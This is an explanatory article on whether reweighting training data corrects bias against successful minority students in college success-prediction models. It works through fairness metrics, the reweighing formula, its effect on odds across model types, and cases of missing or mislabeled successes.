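# Reweighting training data to correct underrepresentation of successful minority students: what it does and does not fix

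## What do colleges predict about students, and how is bias in the predictions measured?

Many colleges use statistical models, fitted to the records of past students, to predict which current students will pass a course or finish a degree. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) found in *Inside the Black Box* that such models wrongly predict failure more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. A common remedy is reweighting, in which an analyst gives some past students' records more influence than others when fitting the model, according to each student's group and outcome. The analyst gives more influence to the records of minority students who succeeded, usually on the grounds that the data contain too few of them. Whether the data do contain too few, and whether reweighting would help if so, depends on what "too few" means and which errors the college wants to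 reduce.

### Inputs, outputs and uses

A success prediction model uses facts about a student to estimate the probability that the student will succeed. These facts usually include test scores, grades, credits earned, parents' education and some details of the high school. Gándara and colleagues used 27 facts and defined success as earning a bachelor's degree within eight years of the expected end of high school. Some colleges also use data the campus already collects, including student ID card swipes (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*). The predicted outcome also varies. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) studied two models for community colleges, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion.

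The analyst fits the model to training data, the records of past students whose outcomes are known. A model can fit those records too closely and learn chance patterns that will not recur, so the analyst holds back some past students as test data and compares the predictions with what happened to them. Gándara and colleagues trained on 80 percent of their students, tested on the other 20 percent, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. They kept the mix of races and outcomes the same in both parts. This makes the results steadier, but the test data then has any error in the mix that the training data has, so a good test result is no evidence that the mix is right.

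*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) lists logistic regression and random forests among the usual models. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Unless the analyst adds extra terms, one more grade point shifts the sum by the same amount for every student.

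A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts students using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their first-year average was above 2.5. The fitting procedure grows each tree on a different random sample of the training data and considers only some of the inputs when choosing each question. Later questions in a tree apply only to the students who reached them, so the same grade can affect the prediction differently for different kinds of students without anyone specifying this in advance.

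One main use of the predictions is to flag students for support. Course Signals, which Purdue University piloted in 2007, combined grades, academic history, demographic characteristics and activity in the online course system into a red, yellow or green signal on the student's course page. It also prompted teachers to contact students. Purdue reported better retention. According to *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), critics replied that some of the gain was a selection effect, because students who stay enrolled longer take more Course Signals courses. Georgia State University runs a much larger system, which monitors hundreds of risk indicators for every undergraduate and sends tens of thousands of alerts a year, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*.

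Colleges also use predictions in admissions and financial aid, and to recommend courses or majors. The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the college uses it. Colleges rarely build the prediction systems themselves. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which vendors such as EAB and Civitas Learning supply the predictions, under contracts that generally deny colleges access to the training procedure. A college without that access has to rely on the vendor to reweight the training data.

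Estimates of how many colleges use such models vary widely, largely because surveys ask about different things. The newest figures come from the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), which the news outlet Inside Higher Ed ran with Hanover Research in March and April 2026. Of the US technology chiefs who answered, 54 percent reported using predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, 55 percent to predict enrollment and retention, 26 percent for personalized advising and 21 percent for recommending courses, while 17 percent did not use it for student success at all. But only 130 people answered, 6 percent of those invited. The margin of error is 8 percentage points, which does not account for the possibility that well-equipped colleges were more likely to reply.

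Survey results also depend heavily on wording. When Flaherty and Custer asked the same officers where their institutions use artificial intelligence, 28 percent reported some kind of AI in admissions, but only 21 percent said it was used to predict student performance, so many evidently do not think of predictive analytics as AI. Older figures differ even more. Gándara and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 89 percent of respondents had made "some investment" in predictive analytics, while *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) repeats a 2019 estimate of about a third of US institutions, roughly 1,400. A reasonable guess is that about half of US colleges now use predictions to flag students, and considerably fewer use them to steer course choices.

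### Two kinds of error

Suppose a college tests a model on 200 past students, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only two scores. The college predicts success for every student who scores 0.5 or more.

| Group | Score | Prediction | Succeeded | Did not succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | success | 60 | 15 |
| A | 0.4 | failure | 10 | 15 |
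| B | 0.8 | success | 40 | 10 |
| B | 0.4 | failure | 20 | 30 |

The base rate is the fraction of a group that succeeds, which is 70 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. Success counts as the "positive" outcome, so the false negative rate is the share of successful students for whom the model predicted failure. It is 10 out of 70 in group A (14 percent) and 20 out of 60 in group B (33 percent). The false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful students for whom the model predicted success. It is 15 out of 30 in group A (50 percent) and 10 out of 40 in group B (25 percent). The model therefore underestimates successful students more often in group B and overestimates unsuccessful students more often in group A.

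Both kinds of error in an early warning system affect students. McConvey and colleagues built a composite case from fieldwork at a college in Ontario, in which an adviser starts the term with a list of forty flagged students. One of them, a false negative, is managing well. She takes up a scarce appointment and reads the flag as a judgment that she does not belong. The false positive is an international student who is struggling in his third language but is not on the list because he has a high score. The adviser learns of him only when he fails to register for the next term.

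Some researchers count failure or dropout as the positive outcome instead, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative." *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026), on an introductory computing course, uses "false negative" for a failing student whom the model misses, which is a false positive in the terms used here. Its model caught 87 percent of the failing students, so its false positive rate in our terms is 13 percent. The false negative rate can't be calculated from this figure because it depends only on the students who passed.

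### Measures that compare groups

Statistical parity requires equal rates of predicted success across groups. The hypothetical model predicts success for 75 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, so it misses parity by 25 percentage points. This measure does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would still miss parity by 10 points, because 70 percent of one group succeeded and 60 percent of the other.

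The next three measures do take the real outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, so that students who are going to succeed have the same chance of a correct prediction whatever their group. Here the gap is 19 points (33 percent against 14). Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, and that gap is 25 points. Equalized odds requires both at once. Gándara and colleagues turn it into a single number by averaging the two gaps, which gives 22 points for the invented students. In symbols, with *Y* for the real outcome, *Ŷ* for the prediction and 1 for success, the equal opportunity gap is

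P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group A) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group B).

Replacing *Y* = 1 with *Y* = 0 gives the gap in predictive equality, and dropping the condition on *Y* gives the gap in statistical parity.

All of these depend on where the college draws the line between predicted success and predicted failure. Calibration uses the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on that line. A model is calibrated if students with the same score succeed at the same rate in every group, and that rate matches the score. The invented model is calibrated. Of the students who scored 0.8, 60 out of 75 succeeded in group A and 40 out of 50 in group B, or 80 percent of each. Of those who scored 0.4, 40 percent succeeded in each group.

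The c-statistic, also known as the AUC, measures how well a model ranks students. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful student has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half (*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, 2023). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The c-statistic is 0.68 for group A and 0.71 for group B, so the model ranks students slightly better within group B, even though a successful student in group B is more than twice as likely to get a wrong prediction as one in group A. A college that compared only c-statistics would conclude that if the model favors either group, it favors group B.

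### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) reports that its search of earlier work on student prediction favored equalized odds over statistical parity and calibration. A college might also want calibration, so that an adviser can read a score of 0.8 the same way for every student. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a college generally cannot have both. Their version of equalized odds generalizes error rates to average scores. It requires successful students to have the same average score in each group, and likewise for unsuccessful students.

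The reason is that calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of students who succeed, so the total by which successful students' scores fall short of 1 must equal the total of the unsuccessful students' scores. In group A, the 70 successful students fall short by 18 points in total, and the 30 unsuccessful students' scores add up to 18. Now suppose that successful students in both groups fell short by an average of 0.3. In group A, the total shortfall would be 21 points, so the 30 unsuccessful students would average 0.7. In group B, the 60 successful students would fall short by 18 points, so the 40 unsuccessful students would average 0.45. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, in which case the shortfall is zero.

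Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires coming close to one of those two exceptions, and that this holds whether the scores come from an algorithm or a human judge. Colleges are not close to either exception. In the data of Gándara and colleagues, 72 percent of white students and 56 percent of Black students earned a degree, and the models' predictions were correct about 77 percent of the time. A remedy that evens out the errors in such data will usually have one of two drawbacks. Either a given score no longer corresponds to the same chance of success in every group, or the college has to use different cutoff scores for different groups.

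### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

The case for reweighting rests on the idea that successful minority students are underrepresented in the training data, but researchers use that phrase in at least two senses. Gándara and colleagues justify the method by pointing to their table of degree completion, where the rate is 56 percent for Black students, 63 percent for Hispanic students and 72 percent for white students. In this sense, underrepresentation means a lower success rate. More than half of the Black and Hispanic students in the table still succeeded, although a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that most did not. Elsewhere in the same article, "underrepresentation" refers to the small number of Black and Hispanic students in the data, successful or not. A later summary by Gándara and Anahideh describes reweighting as a change to "the importance of underrepresented groups",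 without mentioning success.

*Small group share* means that the group makes up a small part of the training data. If a model is trained on 10 students from group B and 1,000 from group A, it will mostly fit group A's patterns, and any figure for group B will be unreliable. If six of the ten students succeeded, one more wrong prediction among them moves the false negative rate by 17 percentage points. Similarly, Gándara and colleagues found that fairness gaps varied more across random splits of the data for minority groups than for white students. Adding records from other years or colleges would help. Weighting can increase the ten students' influence on the model, but the estimates would still be based on only those ten.

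A group has a *low recorded success rate* when the data record a smaller fraction of its students as successful than of other students. In the invented table, group B's rate is 60 percent, compared with 70 percent for the other group, and it would still be lower if group B were the larger group. If the records are complete and correct, a lower average score for group B accurately summarizes what happened. Closing a real gap in success requires addressing its causes, such as poorer schools or lack of money. A college may still decide to equalize the predictions, but it should describe this as choosing a fairness condition, not as repairing the sample.

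*Missing successes* means that successful members of the group are absent from the data more often than unsuccessful ones. An analyst can cause this by accident. Gándara and colleagues based their main results on students with no missing entries and reported results with filled-in values separately. If successful Black students had left more blanks than unsuccessful ones, dropping the incomplete records would have removed a larger share of the successes. There is no sign that this happened, but some process of this kind would have to occur for successes to be missing. The remedy is to recover the lost records or, if someone can estimate how many successful students are absent, to give more weight to those who remain.

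A group's recorded success rate can be low because fewer of its students succeeded or because records of successes are missing. Suppose that 70 of the 100 students in group B had actually succeeded, the same share as in group A, but the college had lost the records of 25 of those 70. Its data would show 45 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 60 percent. This is the same rate as in the table above, where no records are missing. The college cannot tell from success rates alone which situation it is in. It needs outside information, such as a full count of the students who enrolled and of those who graduated.

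## How are the weights calculated, and what do they change in a model?

The most common formula for the weights uses only the size of each group and its recorded success rate. It therefore gives almost the same weights whether a group succeeded less often or some of its successes are missing from the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out the formula, which they call "reweighing," in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It is now a standard tool, and AIF360, a software library of fairness methods, includes a version that returns the same data with a new weight for each record.

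### The formula

For a student in group *g* with outcome *y*, the weight is

*W*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*).

Here P(*g*) is the share of all students who belong to the group, P(*y*) is the share who had the outcome, and P(*g*, *y*) is the share who belong to the group and had the outcome. If group and outcome were independent, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and every weight would be 1. A weight above 1 means the combination is rarer in the data than independence would imply. Dividing the top and bottom by P(*g*) shows that the weight is the overall rate of the outcome divided by the group's own rate.

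In an invented cohort, 576 of 800 White students (72 percent) and 112 of 200 Black students (56 percent) succeeded. The overall success rate was 68.8 percent. The weight for a successful Black student is 68.8 / 56, or 1.23.

| Group | Outcome | Students | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | success | 576 | 0.96 | 550.4 |
| White | failure | 224 | 1.11 | 249.6 |
| Black | success | 112 | 1.23 | 137.6 |
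| Black | failure | 88 | 0.71 | 62.4 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a success rate of 68.8 percent. The overall success rate and the size of each group are unchanged, so Black students still make up a fifth of the total. The formula therefore raises a group's low recorded success rate but does not increase its small share of the data. If Black students had succeeded at the same rate as White students, all the weights would be 1, even if there were only ten Black students in the data.

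The analyst then fits the model as usual, but multiplies each student's contribution to the fitting criterion by that student's weight. An error on a successful Black student counts 1.23 times as much as before, and an error on an unsuccessful one 0.71 times as much.

Kamiran and Calders gave three scenarios in which an analyst might want this. In the first, an employment bureau trains a model on past hiring decisions, in which companies favored white men for senior posts. In the second, several interviewers survey hospital patients and interpret ambiguous questions differently, which makes patients in one region seem more anxious than those in another. In the third, a bank cannot observe whether a customer's family would help repay a mortgage, and is tempted to use ethnicity as a stand-in. The recorded outcomes are unreliable in the first two scenarios. In the third they may be correct,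 but the bank cannot legally use ethnicity this way. None of the scenarios involves successful people missing from the data, so the argument that colleges have too few successful minority students in their records needs its own justification.

For fitting methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling. The analyst draws students at random from each of the four combinations until the numbers match the weighted counts. In the invented cohort, the resampled data would include about 138 successful Black students, some of them duplicates, and about 62 unsuccessful ones. In a variant called preferential sampling, the analyst copies or removes the students closest to the line between predicted success and predicted failure, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases.

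Preferential sampling did better than reweighting in their experiments. One experiment used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Men were 19 percentage points more likely than women to earn that much. An ordinary decision tree predicted high income 16.5 points more often for men than for women. Preferential sampling reduced that gap to 3.3 points but lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. Reweighting kept accuracy high but had a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

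### Deleting the group variable instead

A college might hope to avoid reweighting by removing race from the model's inputs. Kamiran and Calders tested that idea on four datasets. They fitted decision trees with and without the sensitive attribute and measured the gap between groups in the rate of favorable predictions.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
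| US census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Crime in US communities | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting the attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data and made little difference in the other three datasets. The remaining inputs are correlated with the attribute, so the model can reproduce much of the disparity without it. Kamiran and Calders called this the redlining effect. In student data, high school characteristics and parents' education could produce the same effect.

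### Scores when the model includes race

The effect of the weights is easiest to work out for a model that includes race and is well specified, which means that it can match the true success rate of every kind of student. Consider all the Black students who have the same grades, credits and other recorded facts, and let *p* be the fraction of them who succeed. Without weights, the best score for these students is *p*. With weights, each success counts 1.23 times and each failure 0.71 times, so the best score becomes the weighted fraction

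*q* = 1.23*p* / (1.23*p* + 0.71(1 − *p*)).

It follows that

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (1.23 / 0.71) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

A student's odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. The weights multiply these odds by 1.73 for every Black student and by 0.86 (0.96 / 1.11) for every White student, whatever the student's record. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with the general rule that weighting one outcome multiplies its odds by the weight.

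Each of these multipliers is the overall odds of success divided by the group's odds. The overall odds in the cohort are 688 to 312, or 2.21, and the odds for Black students are 112 to 88, or 1.27, so their multiplier is 1.73. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, state the same result for logistic regression in terms of log-odds, the sum that the model converts into a probability. In the invented cohort, the weights add 0.55 to every Black student's log-odds and subtract 0.15 from every White student's. The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall success rate is closer to that of the larger group.

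A score of 50 percent means odds of 1. With the weights, a Black student reaches that score with original odds of 1 / 1.73, a probability of about 37 percent. A White student needs a probability of about 54 percent. So a college that fits the model with weights and keeps a cut-off of 50 percent gets the same predictions as one that fits it without weights and uses cut-offs of 37 percent for Black students and 54 percent for White students. Kamiran and Calders rejected separate cut-offs because they wanted a model that did not use the sensitive attribute when making predictions. But if race is an input, the weights have the same effect as separate cut-offs and are harder to notice.

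Reweighting multiplies the odds of every student in a group by the same number, so the order of students within the group and the group's c-statistic do not change. The model is no better than before at distinguishing Black students who will succeed from those who won't. The order of students relative to those in other groups does change, so the c-statistic for all students together can rise or fall.

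If the original scores were calibrated, the new scores are not. Among students with a new score of 0.60, about 46 percent of the Black students and 64 percent of the White students would succeed. An adviser who reads 0.60 as a 60 percent chance of success would be too optimistic about the Black students and slightly too pessimistic about the White students. Whether the original scores were calibrated depends on whether the data represent the students the college wants to predict, which can't be determined from the formula.

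In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) checked the same arithmetic on real medical data in a simpler case, balancing the two outcomes without regard to group. They fitted logistic regressions to predict which ovarian tumors were malignant, using training data in which 518 of 2,695 women had a malignant tumor. They evened out the numbers in three ways: discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones and generating artificial malignant ones.

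By the odds rule, balancing should multiply the odds of malignancy by 2,177 / 518, or 4.2, which adds 1.44 to the log-odds. The balanced models overestimated the log-odds by 1.32 to 1.50. The c-statistic was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. At a cut-off of 50 percent, balancing raised the share of malignant tumors detected from about 30 percent to around 70 percent, but lowering the original model's cut-off to 19 percent had much the same effect. The study did not involve groups, but reweighting by group and outcome applies the same kind of shift within each group.

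### Scores when the model does not include race

Many colleges would leave race out of the model and use it only to calculate the weights. Two students with the same record then get the same score whatever their race, so the model cannot apply one multiplier to Black students and another to White students. It has to apply a single multiplier to everyone with a given record *x*. By the same reasoning as before, and again assuming a model flexible enough to fit each record's success rate, that multiplier is

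*M*(*x*) = [Σ P(*g* | *x*, success) × *W*(*g*, success)] / [Σ P(*g* | *x*, failure) × *W*(*g*, failure)],

where the sums run over the groups. The top is the average weight of the successful students with record *x*, and the bottom is the average weight of the unsuccessful ones. If every student with the record is Black, the multiplier is 1.73, and if every one is White, it is 0.86. Otherwise it lies between the two.

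Suppose, for example, that the model's only other input is whether a student's first-year average was above 2.5, and that in both groups 80 percent of students above 2.5 succeed and 40 percent of the rest do. White students then have the higher overall success rate only because a larger share of them are above 2.5.

| First-year average | Group | Students | Succeeded | Score without weights | Score with weights, race included | Score with weights, race left out |
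|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | White | 640 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Above 2.5 | Black | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 or below | White | 160 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 2.5 or below | Black | 120 | 48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

When the model includes race, the weights make a Black student's predicted odds of success twice those of a White student with the same average, although such students succeed at the same rate. When race is left out, the scores barely change. Even among students with the lower average, where Black students are most concentrated, 57 percent are White, and the multiplier is only 1.14. For students with the higher average, it is 0.92.

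In this case, the weights can help Black students only by changing how much the other inputs count. Weighting reduces the odds of success for a student above the line from 6 times those of a student below it to 4.9 times. White students with low averages therefore gain a little, and Black students with high averages lose a little. Because the multiplier varies with the student's record, students within a group can also change rank when the model has many inputs, which can change the group's c-statistic.

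A logistic regression without race will not follow the formula exactly, because it has to fit all the records with a limited number of coefficients. Ionescu and colleagues note that removing race may alter the effects of reweighting, and cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness interventions affect groups less predictably when decisions do not use the sensitive attribute. The same weights may change many of a college's predictions or none, depending on whether race is an input.

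### Parity in the data and parity in the predictions

Weighted data always pass a test of statistical parity, since the formula sets each group's success rate equal to the overall rate. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) reports this result in a benchmark of four methods for altering training data. Before reweighting, the gap in favorable outcomes was 19.5 percentage points in US census data on income, 13.5 points in data on criminal defendants and 7.5 points in German credit data. After reweighting, it was zero in all three. This confirms that the software did the arithmetic correctly, but it is not evidence that reweighting works. Another method in the benchmark also reached zero on the German data, by labeling all 1,000 applicants as good credit risks.

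Parity in the weighted data does not guarantee parity in the model's predictions. In the example with first-year averages, the model without weights predicts success for 80 percent of White students and 40 percent of Black students. If race is left out of the model, reweighting does not change this 40-point gap, because neither score crosses 0.5. If race is included, every Black student scores above 0.5, and the gap becomes 20 points in favor of Black students. The weighted data have perfect parity in both cases. Real models produce many different scores, so reweighting changes their predictions less abruptly, but the predictions can still lack parity.

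Reweighting multiplies the odds, which has little effect on scores near 0 or 1. Real models fall between two extremes. If the inputs predicted the outcome perfectly, every score would be 0 or 1 and the weights would change nothing. If the inputs were useless, every student in a group would have the same score, and the weights would make those scores equal across groups.

Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect in 3,000 rounds of simulated data, where they knew every recorded outcome was correct. The event they predicted occurred in 10 percent of one group and either 7 or 13.5 percent of the other, and group membership was an input. With logistic regression, reweighting roughly halved the gap in predicted events, from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points when the second group had the lower rate and from 4.1 to 2.1 points when it had the higher rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.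 Their models had a c-statistic of about 0.96, far better than most predictions of student success. In student data, more scores would therefore probably lie close enough to the cut-off for the weights to move them across it.

Oldfield and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the census data and compared the groups at every cut-off from 1 to 99 percent. After reweighting, the gap in favorable predictions was closer to zero at most cut-offs, though it still fluctuated. They found no noticeable loss in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people with the favorable outcome and for people without it.

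### Why the weights may do less in flexible models

The odds rule assumes that each score reflects a mixture of successes and failures, because the weights work by changing the proportions of that mixture. Consider a leaf of a decision tree, the group of training students who gave the same answers to all the tree's questions. With *s* successes and *f* failures, all from group *g*, the weighted prediction is

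*W*(*g*, success) × *s* / [*W*(*g*, success) × *s* + *W*(*g*, failure) × *f*].

In a leaf with two successful Black students and one unsuccessful one, the weights raise the prediction from 0.67 to 0.78, multiplying the odds by the expected 1.73. But if every student in the leaf had the same outcome, the prediction is the same under any weights. It is 1 if all succeeded, because *f* is zero, and 0 if all failed.

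Random forests often consist largely of such leaves. According to *Random Forests for Big Data* (2015), analysts typically let each tree grow until every leaf holds only one outcome. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) notes that scikit-learn, a popular software library, allows leaves with a single training example by default. Weights can still affect such a forest indirectly by influencing which questions each tree contains. Resampling can do more, since adding or removing students changes which outcomes the leaves contain. An analyst who wants the weights to have their full effect can require each leaf to hold more students.

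In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting had smaller effects in tree-based models. It reduced the false negative rate (here, the share of events missed) for a minority group with the lower event rate by 11.2 percentage points with logistic regression, 10.9 with a small neural network, 7.5 with a random forest, 5.4 with gradient boosting (which adds many small trees in sequence) and 4.3 with a single decision tree. Leaves with only one outcome can't fully explain this pattern, because the effect was smaller in the single tree than in the forest even though the single tree had to have at least 20 records in each leaf and the forest only five. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the tree-based models had smaller gaps between the groups to begin with, which left less to correct.

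Kamiran and Calders seem to disagree, since they concluded that altering the data works better with unstable methods such as decision trees. However, their controlled test of this changed some of the recorded outcomes, not the weights. In a leaf where every student has the same outcome, changing outcomes can reverse the prediction, but changing weights cannot.

Tree ensembles react to changes in the mix of training data, but their odds may shift by an amount that is hard to predict from the formula. An analyst who has balanced the outcomes in the training data can normally recover calibrated scores by dividing the odds by the known multiplier. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that this correction fails for random forests, whose average prediction varies with technical settings such as how many inputs the procedure considers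 for each question. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a comparison on five datasets, found that calibration in tree ensembles got steadily worse as analysts oversampled the rarer outcome more heavily.

Goto compared gradient-boosted models that differed only in their weights and predicted which products a bank's customers would add. The weights ranged from 78 to more than 8 million and badly damaged the ranking of products. The odds rule accounted for only 23 percent of the damage in the boosted trees, but 98 percent in a neural network trained on the same records. Much of the discrepancy arose because huge weights pushed many predictions to exactly 1, creating ties. For products without ties, the shift was close to what the rule implies. Weights between 0.71 and 1.23 are very unlikely to cause such ties, so boosted trees fitted to student data should follow the rule more closely than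 Goto's did.

Weights can lose their effect on neural networks for a related reason. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and weighted one kind of picture up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after many passes through the data, networks trained with very different weights made similar predictions. The effect faded because the networks had learned to classify every training picture correctly, which left no errors for the weights to make more or less important. A penalty on large coefficients restored part of the effect, but its size then depended on the strength of the penalty, which is a poor way to control it.

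Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained this finding mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). For example, if a straight line can perfectly separate two outcomes, long training leads to the line with the widest margin between itself and the nearest points. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which doesn't move that line. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that this happens because the usual fitting criterion's penalty on a correctly classified point shrinks exponentially as the point gets further from the line. With a penalty that shrinks more slowly, the weights affected the result even in models that fitted the training data exactly.

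Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied training before that limit in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network took about 183 steps to learn to tell the two rare digits apart. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They also proved, in a simplified model, that the weights change the order and speed of learning but not the end point. An analyst who stops training early therefore keeps some of the benefit, but the amount depends on when training stops.

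*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies models with fewer coefficients than training examples, but not far fewer. Weights still work in these models but have to be stronger than the standard ones. In their theory, if a fifth of the examples have the rarer outcome and there is one coefficient for every five examples, the rarer outcome needs a weight of 7 rather than the usual 4 to equalize the two outcomes' error rates. As the number of examples per coefficient grows, the required weight returns to 4.

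The weights should have nearly their full effect in a logistic regression on student records, because the model cannot fit every student exactly. With 1,000 students and the 27 inputs that Gándara and colleagues used, there are about 37 students for each coefficient, and students with similar records often have different outcomes. A random forest with tiny leaves or a large neural network can fit the same students almost exactly.

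An analyst can find out which case applies by fitting the same model with and without weights and comparing each test student's log-odds. In the invented cohort, weighting a model that includes race should raise the log-odds by about 0.55 for Black students and lower them by about 0.15 for White students. Much smaller changes would mean that the weights have little effect on the model.

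## When does upweighting successful minority students give the right answer?

Upweighting successful minority students is the right correction if some of them are missing from the data at random and the analyst knows what share is missing. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) makes the strongest case for it, showing that ordinary training on such data can produce a model that predicts failure for an entire group, and that reweighting can repair the model. The repaired model makes fewer mistakes about real students, so even a college that cared only about accuracy would want the weights.

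### Successes missing at random

Blum and Stangl's model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share *r* of all students. Each group has a best possible rule for predicting success from the recorded facts, and the two rules may differ. A student is "promising" if their group's best rule predicts success, and the same share *p* of each group is promising. The recorded facts do not determine the outcome, so even the best rule is wrong with probability η for every student. Both groups therefore have the same base rate of success, *p*(1 − η) + (1 − *p*)η.

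Each successful student in group B then stays in the training data with probability β, whatever else is on their record, and everyone else stays in. One of Blum and Stangl's illustrations uses *p* = 1/2, η = 1/3 and β = 1/3. With 180 students in group B, the numbers are as follows.

| Group B | Really succeeded | Really failed | Successes in the data | Failures in the data | Successes after weighting |
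|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Not promising | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

In the data, failures outnumber successes even among promising students, so the rule with the fewest recorded errors predicts failure for everyone in group B. It makes 30 errors on the 120 remaining records, while the rule that works best for the real students makes 40. But predicting failure for everyone is wrong about all 90 real students who succeeded.

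The remedy is to give each successful minority student left in the data a weight of 1/β, which is 3 here. Such a student has a one in three chance of staying in the data and counts three times if they do, so on average they count once, as they would in complete data. For any model, the weighted error on the incomplete data therefore equals, on average, the unweighted error on the complete data. With enough records, the model that minimizes one also minimizes the other. This argument does not require equal base rates or equal noise.

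Equal base rates matter if the analyst has to infer β. If group A's records are complete and both groups have the same true success rate, β is group B's recorded odds of success divided by group A's. In the example, group B's odds are 30 to 90 and group A's are even, so β is 1/3. If the true base rates differ, the same division gives the wrong β.

Missing successes do not harm the predictions if there is no noise, because every promising student then succeeds and those left in the data are all successes. With noise, the model predicts failure for all of group B once β, the share of the group's successes left in the data, falls below η / (1 − η), where η is the noise rate. The models that Gándara and colleagues tested were wrong about 23 percent of the time. At that noise level, about 70 percent of the successes would have to be missing for this to happen.

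But real students come in more than two kinds, and losing a smaller share of the successes can still change some of their predictions. If half of a group's successes are missing, every member's odds of success in the data are half what they should be. The model then predicts failure for a student whose real chance of success is between 50 and 67 percent.

### Successes recorded as failures

In Blum and Stangl's second case, nobody is missing, but the college records each success in group B as a failure with probability ν. They give the remaining successes a weight of

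*Z* = [1 − *a*(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − *a*)],

where *a* is group A's success rate. This weight makes group B's odds of success equal to group A's. It is larger than 1/(1 − ν) because each mistake adds a failure as well as removing a success.

Suppose the college wrongly records half of the successes among the same 180 students as failures. The data then show 30 successes and 60 failures among promising students, and 15 and 75 among the rest. *Z* is 3, so the weighted successes are 90 and 45. Successes now outnumber failures only among promising students, so the model makes the same predictions as the best rule. Blum and Stangl proved that this works for any ν below 1, given their assumptions about noise and base rates.

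The weighted scores are still too close to the base rate. Promising students get a score of 60 percent when their real chance is 67 percent, and the others get 37.5 percent instead of 33. A weight can exactly correct for missing successes because they reduce every student's odds by the same factor. Mislabeling instead reduces every student's probability by the same factor, and no single weight can reverse that for students with different chances. These errors might not matter to a college that uses only yes-or-no predictions, but they would mislead an adviser who reads the scores.

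*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It concludes that the standard weight formula, which Calders helped devise, assumes a particular kind of sampling bias and does not address mislabeling.

### Distortions that cancel out

Reweighting can also fail completely. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, a quarter of each group is promising and there is no noise, so those students succeed and the rest fail. In group B, the college loses the records of two-thirds of the students who fail (β_NEG = 1/3), keeps the records of all who succeed (β_POS = 1) and records half of those successes as failures (ν = 1/2). Something like this could happen if a college deleted the records of students who left in the first few weeks and counted transfers as dropouts.

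Of 120 students in group B, 30 succeed and 90 fail. The data include 60 of them, with 15 recorded successes, 15 successes recorded as failures and 30 real failures. The recorded success rate is 25 percent, the same as in group A, so the weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Half of the promising students in the data appear as failures, so predicting success and predicting failure fit their records equally well. If ν, the share of successes recorded as failures, rises to 52 percent, the weight rises only to about 1.06, which is too little to stop the model from predicting failure for the whole group.

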